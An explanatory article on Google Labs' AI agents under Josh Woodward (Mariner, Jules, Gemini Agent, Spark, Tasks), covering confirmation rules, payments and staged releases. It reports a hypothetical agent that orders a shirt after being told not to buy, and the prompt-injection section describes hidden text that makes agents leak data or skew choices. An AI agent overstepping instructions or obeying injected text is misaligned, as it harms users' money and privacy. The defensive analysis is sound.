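# Josh Woodward on AI agents: Project Mariner, Jules and Gemini agent features

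## Josh Woodward, Google Labs and the agents they built

Josh Woodward is the Google vice president who runs Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental AI products, and the Gemini app, its AI assistant. Google put him in charge of the app in April 2025 and later of AI Studio, the site where developers try out Gemini models. Earlier, he helped found Google's Next Billion Users effort and create Chromebooks, according to *Josh Woodward*, his profile on Google's blog.

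Since December 2024, Woodward's teams have released several AI agents, which are AI systems that not only answer questions but also carry out steps for a user, such as clicking, typing, buying and editing code. Project Mariner worked in a web browser, and Jules worked on software code. Gemini Agent, Gemini Spark and Tasks came later, inside the Gemini app. Woodward has spoken publicly about when these agents have to stop and ask the user, who gets access first, and what agents cannot yet do.

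The way Labs works explains much of what became of these products. Woodward described it in an early 2025 podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*. An earlier Google Labs went dormant, and the current one dates from about 2022. Its teams, often four or five people, try to get an idea into users' hands in 50 to 100 days. They have no multi-quarter roadmaps, and they celebrate when a new project reaches 10,000 weekly users, too few to show up on most Google dashboards. Some projects then "graduate" to another part of the company, as AI Studio did when it moved to Google's AI research lab, Google DeepMind. Others stay in Labs. "Another good outcome is we stop it," Woodward added, and the team moves on to another project.

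### What makes a system an agent

If someone wants to fly from San Francisco to Singapore next Friday, a chatbot can suggest airlines and explain the fares, but the person still has to book. An agent can open the flight site, fill in the dates, compare the results and proceed towards the payment page. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described such systems in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, which announced a new generation of models in December 2024. He wrote that "agentic" models understand more of the world around the user, think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision". Woodward told Sequoia Capital that models can now not only handle knowledge and writing but also do things.

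The line between chatbots and agents is not sharp, since a chatbot that searches the web before it replies has already taken an action or two. The biggest difference is that an agent's mistake can take effect immediately, such as when a wrong click submits a form, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone relies on it.

Mariner depended on computer use, the industry's term for a model reading a screen, moving the pointer, clicking and typing much as a person would. Jules needed little of that because it worked directly on code files.

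### How Project Mariner worked

Woodward says Mariner began when his team saw this ability developing in Google's models and wanted to find out what would happen, good and bad, if a model controlled someone's browser. They built it as a Chrome extension because that was quick, and went from the idea to something people could use in 84 days. Google showed it in December 2024 but gave it only to trusted testers, a small group the company chooses to try a product before its wider release. Semafor's technology editor saw a demonstration at Google's headquarters that month, and *Google reveals new AI capabilities* (Albergotti, 2024) told readers that people outside that group could not use it yet.

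The agent ran in a loop, which Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* divides into observing, planning and acting. It first took in what the browser displayed, both the pixels and the page's elements, including text, code, images and forms. It then worked out a series of steps from the user's request and showed an outline of them. After carrying out a step by clicking, scrolling or typing, it looked at the changed page before continuing. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) describes the same cycle more simply, saying that the agent took frequent screenshots, recognised the buttons and text in them, and then clicked or typed. The agent reported what it was doing as it worked, and the user could give it further instructions, stop it or take over.

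In one Google DeepMind demonstration, Mariner searched a user's Google Drive for a family recipe, noted which ingredients were missing, and added them to a cart on the grocery service Instacart. Because the agent used the same pages people use, neither site had to build anything special for it. But the model had to process another image for each new screen, which takes time and computing power.

Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, who wrote the technical part of Pichai's announcement, described two limits on this first version of Mariner. It could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab, and it asked the user for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. They also named the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or email to make the agent follow their instructions. An agent that must read pages to act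 on them will eventually read such text. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google was training the model to put the user's instructions first.

The active-tab rule let users see what the agent was doing, but it also tied up the browser. In May 2025 Google moved Mariner from the user's PC to virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on Google's servers, so that people could keep working while it ran, according to ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner*. Jaclyn Konzelmann, who oversaw computer-use agents at Labs, demonstrated the difference in Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*. The episode's summary calls the old version a "disruptive browser takeover" and the new one a background assistant.

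According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, the help page for this second version, a subscriber could run up to ten tasks at once. For each one, Mariner showed a live view of the site it was on and a written list of its steps. The user could pause the task, cancel it or take over the controls, and could replay the steps afterwards. When the agent needed something from the user, it paused and the task went into a list headed "Needs attention". Users could also teach Mariner a job by recording their screen while they did it and talked through it. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps, which they could edit and run again later.

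Users supervised the first version by watching its one tab. The second version ran ten browsers at once, too many to watch, so users looked through a queue and stepped in where needed.

That is close to what Woodward had said he wanted. While Mariner was still limited to one tab, he told Sequoia Capital that whether the agent could complete tasks in a browser was a near-term question. The bigger question was how people would interact with computers once they had "an infinite number" of such agents. He presented Mariner as a way of finding out, and said he did not yet know whom it was for. When his interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that she enjoyed booking flights, Woodward replied that the best uses might turn out to be in businesses. Testers liked Mariner for what he called high-toil activities, the chores that make people grumpy, and more of those were turning up at work than at home.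 One team wanted it for a call centre, where staff follow a complicated procedure to take over a customer's malfunctioning computer remotely. Salespeople wanted it to update all the separate systems that need it after a customer call.

### How Jules worked

Google introduced Jules in the same December 2024 announcement and opened it to the public in May 2025. That month, Kathy Korevec, a director of product management at Google Labs, explained how the agent worked in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025). A developer gave Jules a job, such as fixing a bug or writing tests, and it did the job alone. Korevec wrote that Jules was not a "co-pilot", meaning a tool that suggests the next line while a programmer types.

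The developer first connected Jules to GitHub, a code-hosting service, and chose which repositories (project files and their change history) it could open. For every task, Jules started a fresh virtual machine, copied the repository onto it and installed the other software the project needed, according to Google's *FAQ*. It showed its plan and reasoning before it changed anything, and the developer could alter the plan then or later. Jules then edited the code, often across several files, and created and ran tests, which TechRepublic's *Google's Jules AI Coding Agent Now Generally Available* lists among the agent's tasks. If something failed, Jules tried again, and if it kept failing, it marked the task as failed and notified the developer. Google names broken setup scripts and vague requests as common causes of failure.

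In August 2025 the team added another check, a "critic" agent that reviewed every proposed change for subtle bugs, missed cases and inefficient code, and Jules used the criticism to improve its work before handing it over (Google, 2025). The developer received a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. Jules could submit the changes to GitHub as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can inspect before accepting.

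Google called this way of working asynchronous. Korevec told SiliconANGLE (2025) that with Jules you could "close your computer and walk away from it" and find the work done hours later. Most rival tools at the time required the programmer to stay in the session and watch the output after each prompt.

Both agents ended up working in the background on Google's machines, but they involved the user at different points. Jules edited a copy of the code, and its mistakes stayed there until somebody accepted the pull request, so one careful review at the end could catch a mistake made at any point. Mariner acted on live websites, where an order or a submitted form takes effect at once. A review at the end would be too late, so Mariner had to interrupt the user during the job.

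### From Mariner to Tasks

In March 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED that Google had moved some of the Labs staff working on Project Mariner to higher-priority projects. MediaPost notes that WIRED's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Google confirmed the changes, according to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, and said it would use what the team had learned in other products, including Gemini Agent. Two months later an X user noticed a message on Mariner's web page saying the service had shut down, and Android Authority reported the closure on 6 May.

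Why Google did it is less certain. Android Authority points to the computing power that constant screen-reading needs, and to the growing popularity of agents that do more than click on links, such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which programmers run from a command line. The Decoder draws a comparison with OpenAI's browser-based ChatGPT Agent, which fell from an initial four million paying users a week to below one million within a few months. These explanations are the outlets' own, and Google's statement covered only where the work would go next.

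Developers got Mariner's computer use through the Gemini API, which lets other companies build Google's models into their software. Consumers got it in the Gemini app through Gemini Agent, an experimental feature for jobs with several steps. Google Cloud announced a separate workplace product with almost the same name in October 2026. Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background, joined the app the month Mariner closed, and Google renamed it Tasks that autumn.

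| Name | Launch | Where it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Web browser | Closed in May 2026 |
| Jules | December 2024 | Code repositories | Closing since October 2026; its abilities are going to Google Antigravity |
| Gemini Agent | November 2025 | Gemini app | Took in features from Mariner |
| Gemini Spark | May 2026 | Gemini app | Became Tasks |
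| Tasks | October 2026, as the new name for Spark | Gemini app, and by text or email | Free in six countries since November 2026 |

*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reported that, since an update on 17 November 2026, Tasks can phone businesses, make appointments and buy things, and people can send it jobs by text or email. Woodward said he asked it to arrange a service when the check-engine light came on in his minivan, and it called two nearby dealerships and found a time that suited his Google Calendar. He also had it work out why an electricity bill was so high and buy a USB-C charger at the best price. The app's home screen now has a switch between "Chat" and "Tasks", which lets users choose between a chatbot and an agent. Google has given up the separate browser tool but kept the ambition behind it. It has also settled, at least in the Gemini app, on the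 household errands that Woodward was unsure about in 2025.

Jules lasted about half a year longer than Mariner. On 29 October 2026 its team announced on X that Google would wind it down and bring its technology into Antigravity, the agent-based software development platform Google had launched in November 2025. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) reported that the post described Jules as an experiment and promised that the combined product would run remote tasks in the background as Jules had. The shutdown is gradual, though the technology site TechRadar gave its report the blunter headline *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026). Developers can keep working in their existing sessions until 11 November 2027, according to 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026), a Ukrainian report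 based on TechRadar's; Europa Press gives no date. After that they will be able to read their old projects but not continue them. They can already download their plans, activity logs and code changes.

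## When the agent must ask the user first

Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Woodward in early 2025 when computer use would be accurate and fast enough for everyday jobs. He said that models still struggled to hit the exact point on a screen and that nobody had worked out when people want to be involved. One user might want to know about every purchase, while another might say, "I'm okay for $5 but nothing more than that." Woodward thought such controls would take serious research into how people use computers, and he called them "more unsolved".

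Mariner had rules against buying anything and against accepting any terms of service. Woodward called them "very blunt" and expected people to want more specific ones. His account does not quite match the December 2024 announcement, in which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Mariner asked for confirmation before a purchase. Mariner was not supposed to spend money on its own under either rule, but the announced rule would let it place an order once the user agreed, while the rule Woodward described would leave the user to place it. Google may have changed the rule in between, or Woodward may have been simplifying.

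A flat ban is easy to understand, and the agent does not have to judge what counts as a small purchase. But the user has to finish every errand that ends in a payment.

Woodward announced Gemini Agent in November 2025 in Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, promising that it would seek confirmation before "critical actions like making purchases or sending messages". Users can take over at any time and, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), can also pause it. In one example, a user asks for help booking a mid-size SUV for under $80 a day. Gemini finds the flight details in the user's email, compares rentals within the budget and prepares the booking, but the stated budget does not give it permission to spend the money.

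Purchases and messages are easy to recognise as critical, but other actions are less clear. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* lists making restaurant reservations and rebuilding a calendar among the jobs the agent can do "with your supervision". A reservation can carry a cancellation fee, and a moved meeting affects everyone invited, but neither is among Google's examples of critical actions.

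In May 2026 Google launched Spark, which works in the background even when the user's phone is locked. Woodward compared using it to "giving a teenager their first debit card", and said it would draft an email without sending it. Techlicious reported Google's assurance that Spark would ask before actions such as spending money or sending an email. That is stricter than the comparison suggests, because a parent who hands over a debit card limits the damage through the balance and often learns about a purchase afterwards.

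Tasks, formerly called Spark, strikes a similar balance between acting alone and asking first. Woodward described it in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026), his November post on the free release. Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), reports that users can set a hard spending cap in advance. Gemini also pauses for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". A Japanese report, CoRRiENTE's *Google「Gemini」が電話予約から買い物まで代行。AIが日常の用事をこなす新機能「Tasks」* (2026), describes an "Always allow" setting that lets users skip confirmation for actions they have approved in advance, such as regular chores.

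### What a spending cap changes

By default, Tasks still asks the user at checkout even if they have set a spending cap. Newsroom America presents the cap and the pause before "Buy" as separate safeguards, and Steele reports both a user-set budget and human approval before Gemini gives out payment information. 蕃新聞's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on The Verge, is the most categorical, reporting that Google says Gemini must get the user's explicit authorisation before any sensitive transaction, including a purchase. None of these reports makes approval depend on the price, so someone who sets a $30 cap and asks for a $20 charger should still expect to approve the order.

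The "Always allow" setting makes it less certain when the agent must ask first. Owen (2026), in *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday*, describes it as a setting for routine actions, much as CoRRiENTE does, but neither specifies whether purchases can count as routine. Owen advises readers to "keep confirmations on for purchases", which implies that they could turn them off, but this is a blogger's reading of Google's post, not a test of the product.

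Woodward's $5 user wanted to hear nothing about purchases below that amount. A cap alone does not allow this, because the user still has to approve every purchase under it. If "Always allow" covers buying, the two settings together would do roughly what Woodward imagined. Otherwise, Tasks has a firmer limit than Mariner had, but the agent still cannot spend any amount without approval.

Gemini follows a similar rule when it operates apps on Android phones. It uses food and ride apps inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the order, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026).

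### How the agent pays

Tasks pays through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules Google published in September 2025 for recording and limiting what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The original design uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital records, so anyone checking them can detect changes. An intent mandate records what the user wants and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. A cart mandate records the exact items and total. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

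If the user is present at checkout, they sign the cart. If they are away, the agent has to rely on the intent mandate they signed earlier, which must already include any limit they care about.

The payment uses a card token, a substitute for the real card number. The shop submits the token, and the card network matches it to the customer's card, so the shop never receives the number. Google supports tokens for some Mastercard and Visa cards, with American Express to follow, Owen writes. Customers keep their card points and purchase protections, and their receipts go to Google Wallet. A token protects the card number if criminals break into the shop's systems, but it does not stop the agent from buying the wrong thing.

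The researcher Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task the user gave.

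Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and show those limits to the user before the agent starts. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The shop and the payment service could then check the limits before accepting an order. Luitel writes that payment systems have begun to put together the components for this.

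US law does not require this yet. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

### Buying a phone charger

One of Woodward's own examples for Tasks was buying a USB-C charger, and the same errand shows how the rules have changed.

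If a user asked Mariner for a charger, the agent would search shops in the browser and put one in a cart. Woodward said it had to stop there, and the user would take over the browser to accept any terms and pay. But according to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, the agent could place the order after asking for approval.

Gemini Agent could compare chargers within a budget, as it compares rental cars, and prepare the order. It would then ask whether to buy, and the user could approve, refuse or take over the page.

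With Tasks, the user can set a cap before Gemini searches Google's product database. Newsroom America reports that in Woodward's case, Gemini asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. Under the default rules, Gemini should pause before it clicks "Buy". Once the user approves, the shop receives a token and the receipt appears in Google Wallet.

The user now has less to do but still decides whether to pay, and sometimes must also make the payment. Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that, according to Google, the agent may hand the final click back to the user. CoRRiENTE attributes this to the way some websites work. In those cases, Tasks leaves payment to the user, much as Mariner did.

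### What Gemini tells a business on the phone

When Gemini calls a business for a user, it does not share payment or private account information with the business unless the user approves, Steele reports. It says at the start of the call that it is an AI, and the business can opt out of such calls.

Gemini called both dealerships at once about Woodward's minivan, waited on hold and had an appointment in under five minutes. Presumably it had to tell them what kind of car he drives, and perhaps his name. The rule about payment and account details would not stop it from sharing that information.

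Newsroom America's account of the call mentions no pause before the booking either. Woodward had asked for an appointment, so his request may have counted as permission to make one. Treating it that way is reasonable for a garage visit, which the user can cancel with another call, but less so for a hotel that charges for cancellations. A user booking such a hotel would be wise to state the terms in the request.

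### Why Jules asks less often

Because Jules worked on a copy of the code, the developer only had to review the plan at the start and the pull request at the end.

An email drafted by Gemini is like a pull request in that the user can read, correct or delete it before anyone else sees it. Woodward has said that Spark drafts emails without sending them. A full grocery cart is also a kind of draft. The user can't review a phone call this way, because the other person hears each sentence as Gemini speaks it.

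### Can hidden instructions get around the question?

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, has warned about agents that combine what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Tasks has all three, since it can read a user's email and files, opens web pages that anyone may have written, and can contact businesses.

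Confirmation helps against some attacks. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. Gemini should ask before it sends the message, and an attentive user would refuse. But an attacker can also try to cause actions that the agent takes without asking. If the agent opens a web address with private information written into it, the site's owner receives that information even though the agent sent no message.

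The attacker could also influence the agent's choice before the final step. Hidden text on a shopping page might lead the agent to rate a poor charger as the best one. The user would then see an accurate checkout page, with the right price and shop, and approve a purchase based on bad advice.

Google's response is a set of automatic safeguards that look for hidden instructions, restrict which links Gemini can open and run each account's tasks on a separate virtual machine. Owen points out that the agent still reaches real websites, businesses and the user's own accounts from inside that machine. Isolation can keep one user's tasks away from another's, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending an email the user didn't want sent.

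### Consent given early, or by habit

A confirmation works only if someone is there to answer it. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page from before the name change, warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". It also says that some tasks may require confirmation, but doesn't promise that all risky ones will. Google advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive information or take sensitive actions.

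That advice is sensible, but it rules out some of the most attractive uses. For example, Techlicious suggests having Spark regularly check credit card statements for forgotten subscriptions, and many people would consider those statements sensitive.

Even when the user is there, they may start approving requests without reading them. Tasks can add lasagne and strawberries to an Instacart order from a text message, or reorder a product from a photo of its empty box, CoRRiENTE reports. A household that shops this way every week could face many nearly identical approval requests. People already click through cookie notices and software warnings without reading them, and they probably won't check the thirtieth grocery order as closely as the first.

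"Always allow" partly helps, because people may pay more attention to questions they see less often, but it means the user consents before knowing the details. Luitel describes a similar problem in Fortune with access tokens, which let one application use another service. Access that a user approved weeks ago can still permit a checkout today, even if today's instruction was only to search. A low spending cap limits what such a mistake can cost, so it is more useful for pre-approved jobs than for purchases the user checks one by one.

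### The data the agent needs

Gemini asks the user before it buys something, but not before it reads each email, because the user gives that permission when they connect an app. Woodward's post describes an assistant that draws on emails, calendars, passwords, photos, files and payment cards. It can connect to more than 60 apps and sign in to some websites through Google Password Manager. To find out why Woodward's electricity bill was $389, it went through past statements and traced the cost to a heat pump that came on around 4 p.m., when prices were at their peak. The answer was useful, and it also shows how much a utility account reveals about a household's schedule.

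Google extended this access to bank accounts just before the free release of Tasks. People can now connect their accounts to Gemini to analyse their spending, but not to make purchases (Bonk, 2026, *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*). The agent therefore can't spend directly from the account, but a successful prompt injection might still expose the private account history.

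Google argues that it already has much of this information, so users do not have to send it to another company. When it introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use data from a person's Google apps, it left the connections off by default and let users choose which apps to include. Users of Tasks can disconnect apps, change task settings and delete their chat history, but an agent with nothing connected cannot do much. According to Google's help page, users also could not turn off Keep Activity, a privacy setting, and still use Gemini Agent.

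A purchase also creates a record, and approving a $20 charger at checkout does not settle what Google may do with it. ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company policies, recorded a change in what Gemini's privacy notice says about Google Pay. The earlier text said Google could use the history of purchases made in Gemini for personalisation and ads, depending on the user's settings. The revised sentence says only that the history goes to the user's Google Pay activity page, but this does not rule out the earlier uses.

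## Who gets an agent first, and how it reaches everyone else

Google gave each of these agents to a limited group before widening access. It usually started with trusted testers, then added subscribers to its most expensive plan, then everyone else, and Americans usually got access before people in most other countries. Woodward has explained the use of trusted testers in some detail but has said little about the later steps.

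### Starting with a few people

Labs released Mariner after 84 days, but only to trusted testers. Woodward told Sequoia Capital that he expects many projects to fail, because "if they're all working, you're not swinging big enough".

Woodward defends small audiences by pointing out that Google's biggest products began by solving one problem, usually for one user. A dashboard is not much use with so few users at first, so he coaches his product managers to watch people instead and "look at the customer's eyes." Engineers and designers also go to these sessions to see whether people light up when they see the product. He called this "way more art than science".

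Woodward mainly wanted Mariner's testers to help him find out who needed it. He thinks teams often keep changing a product when they should also be trying it on different customers. For business uses, Labs tests with startups and with Google Cloud customers, some of which have their own equivalents of Labs. He also invited listeners to message him if they were interested.

Watching people's eyes is a good way to find demand, but it is unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose an agent orders the wrong thing once in every 10,000 tasks. If 100 testers each give it ten tasks, there is only about a one in ten chance that any of them will see the mistake. If a million people each give it one task, it will make the mistake about 100 times.

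Labs staff also test on themselves. When an interviewer asked whether Gemini could use what Google already knows about a person, Woodward said that most such experiments still used the team's own data and he had opted into a lot of them.

### The release stages

| Agent | Date | Who got access | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Trusted testers | Not on sale |
| | May 2025 | Ultra subscribers | Included in Ultra |
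| Jules | December 2024 | Trusted testers | Not on sale |
| | May 2025 | Public beta | Free, with usage limits |
| | August 2025 | Out of beta | Higher limits with Pro or Ultra |
| Gemini Agent | November 2025 | US Ultra subscribers | Included in Ultra |
| Gemini Spark | May 2026 | Trusted testers, then US Ultra subscribers | Ultra from $99.99 a month |
| | July 2026 | US Pro subscribers | $19.99 a month |
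| Tasks | 17 November 2026 | Adults in six countries | Free |
| | December 2026 | 184 more markets | Free |

Jules reached the public fastest. Korevec announced a beta with no waitlist, open wherever Google's Gemini model was available, and said pricing would come later. Google's *Changelog* (2025) shows how much the team had to fix after launch. Within three days, the team had added computing power to shorten queues. By the end of May, it had set a limit of 60 tasks a day and reported cutting failures by two-thirds. Jules left beta on 6 August, after more than 140,000 public commits (saved sets of code changes).

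Gemini Agent started on the web, for Ultra subscribers in the US, according to TestingCatalog's *Gemini gets Agent Mode, Visual Layout and Dynamic View*.

Spark was limited to testers for the shortest time. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) announced plans to give it to trusted testers that week and to US Ultra subscribers the next. Mariner and Jules had each been limited to testers for about five months. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* reported that the Ultra release followed on schedule with a "Beta" label.

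Spark's first subscribers paid $99.99 a month, according to PC Mag, as quoted in APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users*. Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* noted that Ultra could cost as much as $200, and that the $20 Pro plan got Spark in July while free users still had to wait.

### Different countries, different functions

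Spark's release in other countries was less orderly. Google expanded access on 17 June but left out Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Ultra subscribers there got access four weeks later, in an expansion Woodward announced on X, as Android Authority reported. In November those five countries joined the US as the first to get the agent free. The UK, the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Nigeria missed both summer expansions.

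Woodward announced the free release for "hundreds of millions of people", and Google limits it to users aged 18 and over. Not all of them got the same agent. Rijo points out that Woodward's post promised "advanced features, starting in the U.S." without listing them, and pieces together the limits from its footnotes and instructions:

- Gemini could phone businesses only in the US, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.
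- People who wanted to text it needed a US phone number and an eligible carrier.
- Forwarding emails to it also started in the US.

Rijo also counts card payments among the US features, although Woodward named no country for them in his post. State laws on automated calls may explain the five exceptions. Gemini could not have phoned the dealerships about Woodward's minivan if he had lived in Toronto or Omaha.

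Google had done something similar with Chrome a few months earlier. With the user's permission, Spark could use saved passwords and logged-in accounts to run errands such as arranging apartment viewings, but only in the US at first, according to Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. The same update opened Spark to Pro subscribers in more than 160 additional countries, so most of the new subscribers got Spark without the Chrome features.

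On 2 December Woodward announced that free Tasks was expanding to 184 more markets, for a total of 190. Kárník (2026), in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*, told Czech readers that the European Economic Area, which includes their country, would have to keep waiting. Woodward said he hoped to enable Tasks for Europe next. Privacy regulation appears to be the obstacle, according to Simons (2026) in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*.

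### The testers Woodward recruited in 2026

On 15 June 2026 Woodward invited people to apply for a Gemini App Trusted Tester Program. He wanted "power users" who enjoy trying new technology and would give feedback on unreleased features, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. Applicants had to give their age, region and profession, and describe how often they used AI and their experience with rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. Places were limited, and Google did not say how many people it would accept.

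Jetstream's *Applications Open* (2026) reported that the programme included closed beta tests and accepted applications from Japan, although the form was in English. The programme covered new Gemini app features in general, so members would not necessarily test agents. By then US Ultra subscribers had had Spark for about three weeks, so any testers who joined in June could influence its later features but not its first release.

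Power users are useful because they can compare Gemini with its competitors and describe a fault precisely. They are also likely to write clearer requests than most people and to notice sooner when an agent goes wrong, so an agent that works well for them may still confuse someone who has only used a chatbot for simple requests such as recipes.

Google Labs has a separate tester programme with a longer form, which covers education, gender, languages, everyday software and how applicants spend their time. Labs could use those details to choose a more varied group. Applicants must also agree to give "honest and constructive feedback".

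### What the stages are for

Woodward's own reason for starting small is to learn whether anyone needs a product, and for what, before the team builds more of it.

In 2024, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a safety reason for the staged release, arguing that it was important to go "step-by-step" because an agent like Mariner acts on a user's behalf. The same testers can help with both safety and product learning, since they can report unwanted orders as well as unwanted features. But if the stages are for safety, Google should let more people in once the agent has made few enough serious mistakes, whereas if they are for product learning, it can do so once enough people want the agent.

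Google added some of Spark's riskier powers gradually, which fits Kavukcuoglu's approach. Android Authority reported that the agent could put items in a cart at launch, and that purchases through AP2 were due in the following months. In the Chrome update, Spark could start a flight booking but had to leave the payment to the user.

The November release fits this pattern less well. Google introduced phone calls and card payments in the same update that made Tasks free, so paying subscribers did not have a few months to try them first, though trusted testers may have. Google limited the risk of these functions mainly by restricting availability by country and state.

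Cost is another plausible reason to limit access to subscribers. An agent that works in the background for hours can use far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. Requiring a subscription reduces the number of users and brings in money to pay for their use. Woodward has talked about costs in detail only for AI video, where he called each eight-second clip "obscenely expensive" in early 2025. He also advised building products that benefit as models get "smarter, cheaper, faster", and he applied that advice to Mariner.

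That advice may also explain the timing of the free release. Tasks became free on a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Woodward credited new Gemini models for the December expansion, Simons reports. Woodward may have meant that they make fewer mistakes, that they cost less to run, or both. Either would be a good reason to expand, but only the first relates to safety.

Offering an agent only on a $99.99 plan also gives people a reason to buy that plan. Woodward has not given this as a reason for the order of release, though he did say that Labs starts by asking whether a project could become a business and works backwards from there. Google gave up much of that selling point when it made Tasks free, so subscriptions cannot have been its only aim. A free agent that shops and makes appointments may be worth more to Google for keeping people on Gemini than for selling subscriptions.

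### Are subscribers paying to be testers?

Google's subscribers were, to a large extent, helping to develop a product they were already paying for. Google called Gemini Agent experimental and Spark a beta while it charged for the plans that included them. According to Google, Mariner's users could rate each finished task with a thumbs up or down and choose which kinds of data to include in model training. These are ordinary ways to improve software.

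Mariner's users also had little protection if the experiment ended. Google closed it on 4 May 2026 without warning and directed them to Gemini Agent, according to a PC Mag report quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Jules users, many of whom paid nothing, are getting more than a year to finish their work.

In Google's defence, the labels were clear and nobody had to subscribe. Ultra also includes other products, such as the video model Gemini Omni, so subscribers were not paying $99.99 for Spark alone. A paying customer who keeps using an agent for months is also better evidence of demand than a tester who gets excited at a demonstration.

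Giving a new agent first to people who want early access is reasonable, but the price is harder to defend. Google charged the most for Spark when it had tested it the least, whereas it offered Jules as a free beta and sold higher limits later. The high price also limited who tested Spark. People who spend $100 a month on AI probably have more money and technical experience than most Gemini users, so Google would have learned less about how beginners use the agent.

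### Six months from testers to a free release

Spark went to trusted testers in the week of 19 May 2026 and became free, under the name Tasks, 26 weeks later, on 17 November. That is quick for software that can phone strangers and spend money. Mariner lasted almost 17 months without a free release.

By May, however, Google had been testing agents outside the company since December 2024, and it had used what it learned from Mariner in Gemini Agent. Paying subscribers then used Spark for nearly six months, long enough for many problems to show up that a few testers would have missed.

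The agent kept changing, which weakens this defence. Spark launched on Gemini 3.5, while the free version ran on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and added phone calls and a new way to pay. A new model can fix old mistakes and make new ones, so six months of experience with Spark is only partial evidence about Tasks. Users can catch a new mistake at checkout but not in the middle of a phone call, which is a good reason to have limited calls to 45 states at first.

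## What Woodward says agents cannot yet do, and what the evidence shows

Discussing Mariner in an early 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Woodward said an AI model could now drive a computer, which he called a huge new capability. He said it was accurate "sometimes" but "not at all yet" fast.

### Why clicking is hard

Woodward said models had trouble working out the exact XY coordinates for a click. "You almost want a lat-long of your screen," he said.

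A person moving the pointer towards a button corrects the movement on the way. A model typically receives a still image of the screen and outputs a horizontal and a vertical position, and software clicks at that point. Suppose a flight site shows a calendar in which each day is 40 pixels wide. If the model aims at the middle of Friday but clicks 25 pixels too far left or right, it selects Thursday or Saturday. The site accepts the date, and the agent may then compare fares and fill in the passenger's name without error, but for a flight on the wrong day. A click that misses every button is less harmful, because the page stays the same and the agent can try again.

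Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and an agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one job in three would contain a mistake. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish about 98% of jobs without a mistake. Someone watching a short demonstration would struggle to tell those two agents apart.

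Real tasks are messier than this. Mariner looked at the page again after every step, so it had a chance to notice a wrong date and go back. But a badly designed page can cause several mistakes in a row.

Long tasks also require the agent to remember what it has already done. Woodward thought people underrated long context, a model's ability to take in a lot of material at once, partly because it might let an agent like Mariner "literally just keep going".

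### The WebVoyager score

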